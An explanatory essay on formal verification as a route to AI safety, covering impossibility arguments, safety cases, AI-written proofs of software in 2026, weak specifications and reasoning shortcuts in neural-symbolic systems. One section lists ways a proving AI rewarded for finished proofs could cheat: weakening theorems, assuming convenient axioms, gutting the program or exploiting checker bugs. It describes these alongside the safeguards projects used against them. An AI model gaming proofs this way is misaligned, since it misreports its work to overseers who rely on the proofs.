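In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that the work is important. This is probably his best point. A verified power grid would be valuable, but it would not show that anyone can contain an AI that talks to people. Ammann answers with a more modest goal than proving the AI itself safe, which is to secure infrastructure so that such an AI could do less damage.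 Omohundro similarly describes his aim as making infrastructure safe against AI attacks.

In the same comment, Hatfield-Dodds argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old, and expected ARIA's projects to provide tests. ARIA has since dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems.

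In 2024, Hatfield-Dodds bet one of the framework's co-authors $10,000 against $1,000 on a smaller test. The co-author wins if someone designs a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it, and makes at least three copies by the end of 2026. The lock must then survive expert attempts to pick it until the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds's side of the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of success below 1 in 11. A lock is much simpler than a car, but defining "pick" would still be a large part of the work.

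### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics rules out verified AI. They often rely on Rice's theorem, whose proof can be sketched with the car. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given control program would ever drive through a stop sign. Take any program Q, and write a controller that holds the brake at a stop sign while it runs Q and drives through only if Q finishes. By checking this controller, the checker would determine whether Q halts. Turing proved that no checker can do this for every program.

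*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI that can carry out any computation, and concludes that no procedure can decide whether such an AI is aligned. This limit, like the argument that nobody could contain a superintelligence, concerns arbitrary programs, and an engineer who wants a verifiable controller can design one without Q.

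In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test for alignment works on every AI model, but argue that people can build aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. They also want every AI to stop after a finite number of steps. If an AI always does so and has finitely many possible inputs, trying them all would settle whether it is safe. With camera images this would take far too long, but the question would still be decidable.

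*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* also argues from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, fails to prove some true statements. The paper infers that some AI could be safe even though the system cannot prove it. This is correct, and one example is a car controller that holds the brake while it searches for a contradiction in the formal system, and accelerates if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the car never moves, but the system cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency. Carmakers do not need such a controller, and the theorem does not show that the safety of the controllers they do need is unprovable.

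A newer argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI's input, its output and a safety policy as one string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the string's complexity. The theorem says that for any sound formal system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

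P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the system could prove such a statement for n = 2 million bits.
2. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind and print the x it mentions.
3. That program needs a fixed part, say 1 million bits, plus a few dozen bits to state n.
4. It therefore produces x from little more than 1 million bits, although the system proved that x needs more than 2 million.

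The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. The obstacle is proving that x is complex, which a safety verifier doesn't have to do. Suppose the policy is to brake whenever the reported distance is under 50 metres. The input consists of an image of random noise and a reported distance of 44 metres, and the output is "brake". The noise makes the string highly complex, yet a program can confirm compliance by reading only the distance and the output. Whenever a program can check compliance in this way, the record of the check is a proof of compliance.

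Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each of the AI's outputs. That is a good idea, but one fixed program would check all those proofs, and according to the conclusion, that kind of verifier must fail.

### Safety cases

Hatfield-Dodds wants to extend current methods with whatever works in practice, including experiments and formal verification. Dickson expects proofs about code and simplified models to keep making cars safer, but never to guarantee that they won't crash. Engineers already have a standard way to combine such evidence, called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, along with the reasoning that connects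 the evidence to the claim. The evidence can include tests, expert judgement, operational data and formal proofs.

A safety case for the car at stop signs, on dry roads and at up to 50 km/h, might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The planner leaves enough room to stop if the distance estimate is at most 5 metres too long | Proof | True for every case in the model |
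| The estimate is at most 5 metres too long | 10,000 test approaches with no larger error | Fails in at most about 3 in 10,000 approaches |
| The car can slow by at least 7 metres per second every second | 30,000 measurements, none lower | Fails in at most about 1 in 10,000 approaches |
| Conditions are like those in the tests | Monitors for temperature and light | The car slows down or stops if they change |
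| The list of hazards is complete | Expert review | A judgement, with no figure attached |

If the last two claims hold, the car fails in at most about 4 in 10,000 approaches. This figure is the sum of the two limits, which is valid even if the failures are related. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Testing the whole car in 10,000 approaches would have given a similar figure. The proof is useful because it covers combinations of speed and distance that the tests missed, and because engineers who change the planner can redo it without repeating the drives.

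Lee and colleagues explain why this method is harder to apply to AI. A traditional safety case assumes that engineers built the system to a specification and that it then stays the same. Developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it. If the car's network changes, no one can rely on the figure of 3 in 10,000 until the tests are repeated. Many AI tasks also have no agreed right answer to test against, so the case may show only that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces.

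## Does cheap proof leave the specification as the main obstacle?

The proof about the planner is only one part of the car's safety case, but for decades few companies could afford such a proof. The usual example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls everything else on a computer. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a typical ratio of 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code, and adds that few people can write such proofs productively.

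In 2026, AI took over much of this work. If proofs are now cheap, the hard part may be deciding what to prove.

### What AI proved in 2026

In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough.

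The project started from fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that developers write for testing. A harness takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library, and a testing tool runs the harness on huge numbers of random strings to see whether anything crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each of these tests into a theorem. Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes, so a proof that the program never crashes also rules out those errors.
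2. Another tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the specification automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof for the proof assistant Rocq, which checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the process starts again with the repaired version.

Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to reach because they appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Each proof is about 600,000 lines long. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the program behind such a proof has 18,000 machine instructions, so there are about 33 lines of proof per instruction. That ratio would be impractical if people had to write or even read the proofs.

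Each theorem states that the program ends normally on every input shorter than 64 megabytes, however the modelled operating system responds. This guarantee holds only if the program runs as a single thread and the models of RISC-V and Linux are accurate. Each theorem also applies to only one compiled program, so strictly it doesn't cover the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop.

In November, Google DeepMind announced a proof about Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. Checking the instructions matters because a coding error can ruin a well-designed protocol. Kohli and Chaudhuri count over three million lines of Lean proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof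 Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the study generated about 6.5 million. EconoTimes also reports that the proof covers a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

A third project verified the kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) reports that many copies of Claude Code worked in parallel on a shared codebase of 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

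All of these proofs are about ordinary software, and a neural-symbolic system contains a lot of it. In the car, it includes the rules, the planner, the monitor, the backup controller, the code that converts metres into the scaled numbers a network uses, and the program that runs the network. A camera image with 1.8 million values takes up about 2 megabytes, so a theorem like Anthropic's could state that this program never crashes on any image the camera can produce. But the program treats the network's weights as data, so it can run without a fault even when the network misses a stop sign. Easier proof therefore helps most with the symbolic half of the car, and so far it doesn't help with the claims about road grip or the network's distance estimates.

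### Why nobody has to trust the AI

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme for running code from an untrusted AI relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. In a proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel checks each proof and rejects any in which a language model has included an invalid step.

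An AI that is rewarded for finished proofs has other ways to get one accepted, and the projects of 2026 guard against several of them:

- It could weaken the theorem. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which concerns a data-compression library, forbids its proving agents to edit definitions or theorem statements. An agent that finds its goal unprovable must explain why and propose a correction, and a person then reviews it.
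- It could assume something convenient as an axiom. The xv6 project runs an automatic check that lists every axiom its main theorem depends on.
- It could change the program, since a library that does nothing never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged all repairs for audit.
- It could exploit a bug in the kernel. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

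Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a full set of checks on a proof written by AI. A team of AI agents wrote the formal proof in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens. Lean checked the proof and confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program then confirmed that the agents had proved the same theorem as the one stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. That last check was possible because mathematicians had already agreed on how to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, but there is no agreed formal statement of how a car should behave at a stop sign.

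Large proofs also contain many smaller specifications, such as one for each function in a program. The agents on the xv6 project may rewrite these, and people do not have to trust most of them. If the specification of an inner function is too weak, the proof of the main theorem fails at the step that relies on it. If it's too strong, nobody can prove that the function meets it. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the models of the machine.

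### Correct proofs about too little

The harnesses that Anthropic and Theorem used had the great advantage of already existing. But their developers wrote them to feed random bytes into a library quickly, not to define what the library should do. Lim and colleagues think this makes them poor specifications, and give a small example.

A library has three functions, which open a data stream, read from it and close it. The read function should never return more bytes than remain in the stream, but a bug makes it compare each request with the stream's total size instead. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the remaining size equals the total size, so the bug has no effect and the theorem that the harness never crashes is true.

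Suppose an ordinary program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice. The second request passes the faulty test, because 40 is less than 64, but only 24 bytes remain, so the library reads 16 bytes past the end of the stream, into memory that may hold something else. The program has used the library as intended, and the proof about the harness is still valid.

Lim and colleagues invented this library, but they also examined 29 real ones from the project. On average, the harness called 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For two libraries, it called none of them directly. The functions it does call can run a lot of internal code, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how much of a library a proof covers. Still, it is low enough that calling most of these libraries "verified" would be misleading.

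The proposed remedy is a broader harness that treats the input bytes as instructions. One byte selects the next function to call and another selects its argument, so every legal sequence of calls corresponds to some input, including two reads in a row. The harness skips illegal calls, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash after an illegal call would be the calling program's fault. AI agents work out which calls are legal from the code and documentation, and people check the result. These harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary testing with them found new bugs.

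Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved "from how to prove to what to prove", but their own work suggests it has moved only part of the way. They have written the broader harnesses but proved nothing about them, and offer them to other researchers as open challenges. A proof about one fixed sequence of calls can follow the program from start to finish, but a proof about every sequence has to describe all the states the library could be in after any number of calls, and then show that each function keeps it within them. In the example, the description would be that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. Real libraries need far more complicated descriptions. So the proofs that AI made easy in October were of fairly shallow specifications, and better specifications will make proving harder again.

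AI can also find bugs without a complete specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code asked a model to formalise part of the company's own software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, because formalising code forces both people and models to spell out their assumptions, but they add that it doesn't show the code is correct.

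### "Stop at stop signs", proved and still wrong

The car can have a flawless proof and a useless specification. Take the requirement that at every stop sign, the car's speed reaches zero before the line. Let v(t) be the car's speed at time t and d(t) the distance from its front bumper to the line. A direct translation is:

for every stop sign on the route, there is a time t with v(t) = 0 and d(t) > 0

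An AI could prove this in one line. The car starts its trip parked, so at t = 0 its speed is zero and the line is still ahead. Lean would accept the proof, which is valid even for a car with no brakes.

An engineer who noticed this might require the car to stop within 3 metres of the line. That version also has the opposite fault, because a car that turns into a driveway 40 metres before the sign violates it. A third version requires the car to stop within 3 metres of the line before crossing it, but only if it crosses. The table shows which behaviour each version accepts.

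| What the car does | Should pass | Stops at some point before the line | Stops within 3 metres of the line | Stops within 3 metres if it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 1 metre before the line, waits for a gap and drives on | Yes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Starts from a parking space and drives past the sign at 50 km/h | No | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Turns into a driveway 40 metres before the line | Yes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
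| Stops 1 metre before the line, then pulls out in front of a lorry | No | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Even the third version accepts the last car, because it doesn't require the car to give way. People who say "stop at stop signs" mean this too, but they leave it out because every driver knows it. To add it, an engineer would have to define a safe gap in the traffic, which depends on how fast the lorry is going and whether it might speed up. The third version also accepts a car that never leaves its garage, so it must be paired with a requirement that the car make progress.

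None of these faults is an error in logic, so a better theorem prover would not remove them. An engineer who checked which assumptions the proof of the first version used would have become suspicious, because none of them concerns the brakes. But a proof of the third version would use assumptions about the brakes, the road and the planner, so the same check would raise no suspicion.

The safe gap also shows that work other than specification remains. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and choosing the right abstractions and assumptions. The model needed to verify a compression library is mostly a description of a processor, which many projects can share, but the model for the car must include how the lorry behaves. Engineers would still have to find that out even if they had a perfect specification of giving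 way.

### How well AI writes specifications

Mistakes like the reversed braking rule, where the formula is valid but has the wrong meaning, can be common. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe one benchmark in which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning. They therefore call specification the bottleneck in making AI agents safe.

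Newer models have done much better on a different task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested three AI coding agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The agent must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must also write a program and prove it correct.

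When CLEVER first appeared, the best systems completed the whole sequence for one problem out of 161. The best agent in the new study, based on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems over several runs, and for 97.5% in its best single run, but it could prove only 41.6% of them equivalent to the reference specifications, mainly because of errors in the references. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. An earlier study that used automated testing had flagged only 18 problems.

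In another 13 cases, the description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and the agent and the human author chose different ones. Sosso and colleagues asked the agent to list every reading the description allowed. It produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15 matched the reference.

The 98.8% figure calls for caution because nobody outside the study confirmed that the AI's specifications were right, although the CLEVER team did confirm the errors in its own references. A specification counted as valid if the agent that tried to prove the equivalence judged it a fair reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues then inspected the best agent's work. The problems are also very small, such as functions on lists of numbers. If a car had 50 requirements, each with an independent 97.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 28%.

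Dantas and colleagues' figures come from different models and a different language, so the difference between the two results does not measure progress. The more useful lesson from CLEVER is that about half of its specifications had arguable faults, even though specialists wrote them for a benchmark that others would rely on. An AI may soon write better specifications than most engineers do, if it doesn't already, but it is difficult to know when it has written a better one.

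*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains why specifications are hard to check. People can test a program against its specification, but they can test the specification only against what the user wants, which only the user knows. Suppose someone asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that appears twice. Both are reasonable, and even a more capable AI cannot tell from the request alone which one the user wants.

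Expert reviewers can miss a mistake even in a two-line specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain, which is the same kind of mistake as the parked car.

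### A fault underneath the proof

Even with the right specification, a proof can't guarantee how a real machine will behave if another part of the trusted base is faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives an example from 2026. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

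In the blog post's test, a Claude agent attacked the code with the proofs and documentation removed, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified. The agent ran the program about 105 million times on inputs designed to break it. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside that code.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, a layer of C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. In the usual format, a 64-bit computer can hold numbers only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results wrap around, starting again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then n + 24 comes out as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte file is enough to cause this if the data size recorded in it is enormous.

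The second bug was in an unverified part of lean-zip, the code that opens archive files. This code accepts the size stated in the file without checking it, so it can try to allocate far more memory than the computer has and crash.

The theorem about compression is still true, but it describes a mathematical function. The compiled program behaves like that function only if the runtime works correctly. If the car's planner ran as a Lean program, its proof would depend on the same C++ runtime, however carefully engineers had specified the braking distance.

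Anthropic and Theorem's method deals with part of this problem because the proof is about the machine instructions. The compiled program contains all its library code, so the proof covers the code where a compiler or library bug would appear. Keles points out that this approach has its own large trusted base, since someone still has to validate the models of the processor and of Linux. A practical advantage is that hundreds of proofs can share these models. An error in one would affect every proof that uses it, but many people also have a reason to look for it.

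The attack on lean-zip is good evidence for verification too. Attackers have exploited memory errors in compression software for decades, and over 100 million attempts found no such errors in the verified part. Both bugs were in places that a careful description of the proof would have listed as unverified.

### Who should review the specification, and how

Once a proof assistant has checked a proof, people can spend their time reviewing the theorem, the definitions and the models, but only if these are short enough to read. Lim and colleagues left out two large cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness covering all of them would have been too big to review properly. They argue that an unreviewed harness may not be trustworthy as a specification. Shortening specifications may therefore be as valuable as making them more complete.

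The liblzma project is right to let only people approve changes to a specification, because the easiest way to finish a difficult proof is to weaken the specification. A carmaker's engineers would face the same temptation near a deadline, so the person who approves changes to the car's specification should not be the one who has to deliver the proof.

Reviewers can test a specification with examples instead of judging the formula by reading it. Lahiri describes a way to do this before any program exists. The reviewer collects inputs with known correct outputs, and the specification should accept all of them. A tool then alters the outputs, and the specification should reject as many of the altered ones as possible. For example, the common elements of the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are 2 and 3. If the tool replaces this result with an empty list and GPT-4's specification still accepts it, the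 specification is too weak. In a whole set of specifications, this method found three that experts had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

The examples can also come from the AI. TiCoder looks for inputs on which several plausible programs disagree, and prompts the user to say whether a given output is right. For a program that finds the elements common to two lists, the question might be whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who answers "no" has settled that the result should not contain repeats, without reading any logic. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and the programs were short, but the approach would suit the car well. Almost any driver can watch an animation of a car pulling out in front of a lorry and say that it should have waited,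 though few people can read a formula about v(t) and d(t).

Checking a specification against examples also lets more people take part. Engineers are the right people to decide whether a formula matches a written requirement, but they have no special authority over how long a car should wait for a pedestrian who may be about to cross, which affects people who will never own the car. A regulator could collect judgements on such cases from drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and publish them as tests that every manufacturer's specification has to pass. Manufacturers could still write their own formulas. Any set of examples will miss some situations, just as road tests do, so the regulator would have to add more examples after accidents.

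Some software already has a nearly complete specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib follows the published standard for that data format. Engineers from many companies had spent years relying on that standard and finding its ambiguities. Keles suggests that specifications get harder to write as software gets closer to its users. Engineers can write down the purpose of a car's engine, but no formula defines a comfortable seat. Polite driving through a busy junction is probably also hard to specify.

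Keles also wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and say which properties of which program they have proved. In the past, a reader could assume that a verified kernel came with a meaningful theorem, because a research group had spent years on it and other experts had examined the result. AI now produces far more proofs than those experts could examine. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic software, has begun rewriting its documentation to state more clearly what it has verified, against which specifications and under what assumptions. Instead of advertising a formally verified car, a carmaker that did the same could say that its planner provably stops the car before the line, and list the limits on speed, braking and the network's distance estimate that the proof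 assumes.

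## Do learned symbols mean what the proof assumes?

A carmaker's safety proof would have to assume something about what the network's symbols mean, for example that "stop sign ahead" means there is a stop sign ahead. The network will sometimes be wrong, and engineers can measure how often. But a symbol can also have a different meaning from the one they intended, consistently enough that the whole system still gives the right answers.

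This can happen because developers often train the network without specifying what its symbols should mean. Labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive. It is much cheaper to record what a human driver did and train the network to output whatever symbols make the rules reproduce that action. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed the resulting problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives right answers but its internal symbols have the wrong meanings. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* distinguishes reasoning shortcuts from satisfying a rule trivially, for example by never reporting a stop sign.

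### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose a network takes two handwritten digits as input, each a 0 or a 1, and outputs a symbol for each. A fixed rule then determines whether the two symbols differ. The developers train the system only on the final answer, and the network learns to label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits in the images | Network's symbols | System's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
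| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Same | Same |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Different | Different |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Different | Different |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Same | Same |

More training data would not help, because the table already contains every combination. The fault appears only when someone uses the symbols for another purpose. For example, a program that adds them would return 2 for 0 plus 0.

The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) counts the shortcuts in this task. A network that reads both digits together can report either "same" pair when the digits match and either "different" pair when they don't. Two choices for each of four inputs make 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer perfectly, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If a single network reads the digits one at a time, the only shortcut left is the swap in the table.

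The 2023 study tested whether real systems learn such shortcuts. The researchers trained three kinds of neural-symbolic system on two tasks, with every combination of symbols in the training data, and kept 30 near-perfect runs of each. The first task was to say whether the number of 1s among three bits is odd, and every run learned a shortcut. The second was to add two handwritten digits, and between 82.9% and 100% of runs learned one. When the researchers made the systems process each item separately, none learned a shortcut. In the three-bit task, a network that swaps 0 and 1 throughout gets the answer wrong, because the swap turns an odd number of 1s into an even one.

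### Pedestrians and red lights

Processing objects separately is harder for a car, because a single camera image can contain both a pedestrian and a traffic light. Each object first has to be boxed by a person or by another network, which makes its own mistakes.

Suppose the car's rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. The developers train its network only on whether a good driver stopped, and the network learns to report pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car still does the right thing every time. The company then puts the same network in an ambulance, with a new emergency rule that lets the ambulance pass red lights but requires it to stop for pedestrians.

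| On the road | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stops | Stops, though it could go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Drives at the pedestrian |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stops |

An engineer could correctly prove that the ambulance stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is present, but the ambulance could still hit a pedestrian whom the system labels as a red light. The log would not help much after the accident, because it would show that the ambulance detected a red light and passed it, as its rules allow.

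The swap is one of many possible shortcuts. Three of the four situations lead to "stop", and an unrestricted network can output any of those three for each of them. This gives 3³ = 27 ways to always choose the right action, but 26 of them misidentify at least one situation. If a third symbol stands for a green light, and the car may go only on green with no pedestrian or red light, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of ways rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

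The overview points out that shortcuts do no harm if the system only has to give the same answers under the same rules, so in that case the original car would be as safe as one with correct symbols. But engineers want explicit symbols largely so that they can add rules, reuse components and read explanations, and all of these depend on what the symbols mean. Even a small update can cause trouble. If engineers teach the confused network a new symbol for stop signs, it may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

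### When training recovers the intended meanings

The same counting works for any task with a finite number of symbols:

number of shortcuts = Σ [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1, summed over all relabellings α

Here g is the true combination of symbols in a scene, α is a way of relabelling such combinations, and β is the answer the rules give. The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The final −1 excludes the intended meaning, which always meets the condition.

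According to a theorem in the overview, if the count is zero, a network that fits its training data perfectly must have learned the intended meanings. The theorem assumes unlimited data, images that determine which symbols are true, and rules that determine the answer from those symbols. It also requires that the reasoning step never give full confidence to one answer while the network's confidence is split between symbols that imply different answers. DeepProbLog meets this last condition, but some systems based on fuzzy logic don't.

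Developers can lower the count by changing the rules, the training data, the training objective or the network's design. Adding a few training examples can be enough to rule out wrong readings. Suppose a network learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read the 5 correctly, and therefore the 4 too. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read the 3 correctly, and therefore the 2.

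With limited data, the guarantee is weaker. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that accurate answers lead to accurate symbols if one network reads k items separately and k copies of one value never give the same answer as k copies of another. Adding two digits meets this last condition, but checking whether two bits differ doesn't, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. The limit on the symbol error grows with the k-th root of the answer error. For two digits, cutting the guaranteed limit tenfold requires cutting wrong answers a hundredfold.

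Checking for shortcuts before training is possible but can take a lot of computation. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. One example is a short proof that a task has a shortcut, but no known method can quickly rule out all shortcuts in every case. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. A task can also have a shortcut when no two values can be swapped. Suppose a system learns rock, paper and scissors only from whether the first hand beats the second. Swapping rock and paper would give wrong answers, but reading rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock would give right ones.

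### What the remedies achieve and cost

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. The 2023 study tried this with DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. The F1 scores below combine the share of the system's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and 100 is perfect.

| Training | Actions (F1) | Symbols (F1) |
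|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a penalty for relying on few symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Symbol labels and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Labels improved the symbols by about 21 points and made the actions about 3 points worse. A developer who looked only at the actions would have preferred the systems with the worse symbols. Even with labels, the symbols were far from reliable, partly because the labels were poor for scenes with left turns. Twenty-one yes-or-no symbols also have about 2.1 million combinations, and a flexible enough network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get others wrong.

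Smaller experiments show how much the result depends on the system. In one, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. One kind of system scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Adding digit labels raised its digit score only to 21.5. For another kind of system, labels alone didn't raise the digit score, but labels combined with the penalty raised it from 0.3 to 98.6.

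Training a network on several tasks at once can teach it the intended symbols without symbol labels. On a small set of digit pairs, networks trained only to add scored about 0 at recognizing the digits, while those trained to add and multiply scored at least 98.3. The sum and product of two digits determine which digits they are, but not their order. If the only pairs were (4, 5) and (3, 2), a network could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 and get both answers right. The overview's claim that the two tasks leave only the intended reading doesn't account for this.

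If the developers also train the car's network on what an ambulance should do in each scene, it has to tell a red light from a pedestrian. Only three of the 26 shortcuts remain, and in those the network is wrong only about whether there is also a red light when there is a pedestrian. Neither vehicle's rules depend on that, though a later rule might. This approach requires a second set of recorded decisions, and someone has to think of the right task.

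Rules can help too. Under the rule that a light can't be red and green at once, a network that reports pedestrians as red lights will make an error whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. The rule therefore removes the consistent swap if the training data includes such scenes.

Other methods need only a few labels. A prototype method stores one or more labelled examples of each symbol and classifies new images by their similarity to these examples. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) reports that one example per symbol can provably reduce shortcuts if the network's internal representation separates the symbols reasonably well. Handwritten digits usually meet this condition, but street scenes may not. According to the overview's comparison, researchers have tested four kinds of remedy, including labels and prototypes, on the driving data, and none removed every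 shortcut.

Large pretrained models may have fewer shortcuts, because matching huge numbers of images to captions probably forces them to separate common concepts. Developers can also use them to produce labels cheaply. The overview cautions, however, that these models still misidentify some basic visual concepts. Learning the rules as well as the symbols makes the problem worse, because errors in the two can cancel out, and correct symbols don't guarantee correct rules.

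### Making the confusion visible

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they can still try to find out which symbols it affects. They can compare the symbols with the labels in a labelled test set or, if they don't have one, train several networks and see where they disagree. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, 2024) presents a method that trains such a group and rewards its members for finding different meanings. One member might report pedestrians as red lights, while another does the reverse. The group's average prediction is then uncertain about both symbols but confident about green lights, on which all the members agree.

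According to the overview, 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice, so training takes about 5 to 10 times as much computation. The method also shows developers where a few labels would help most. Disagreement among the networks is good evidence of a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule one out, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

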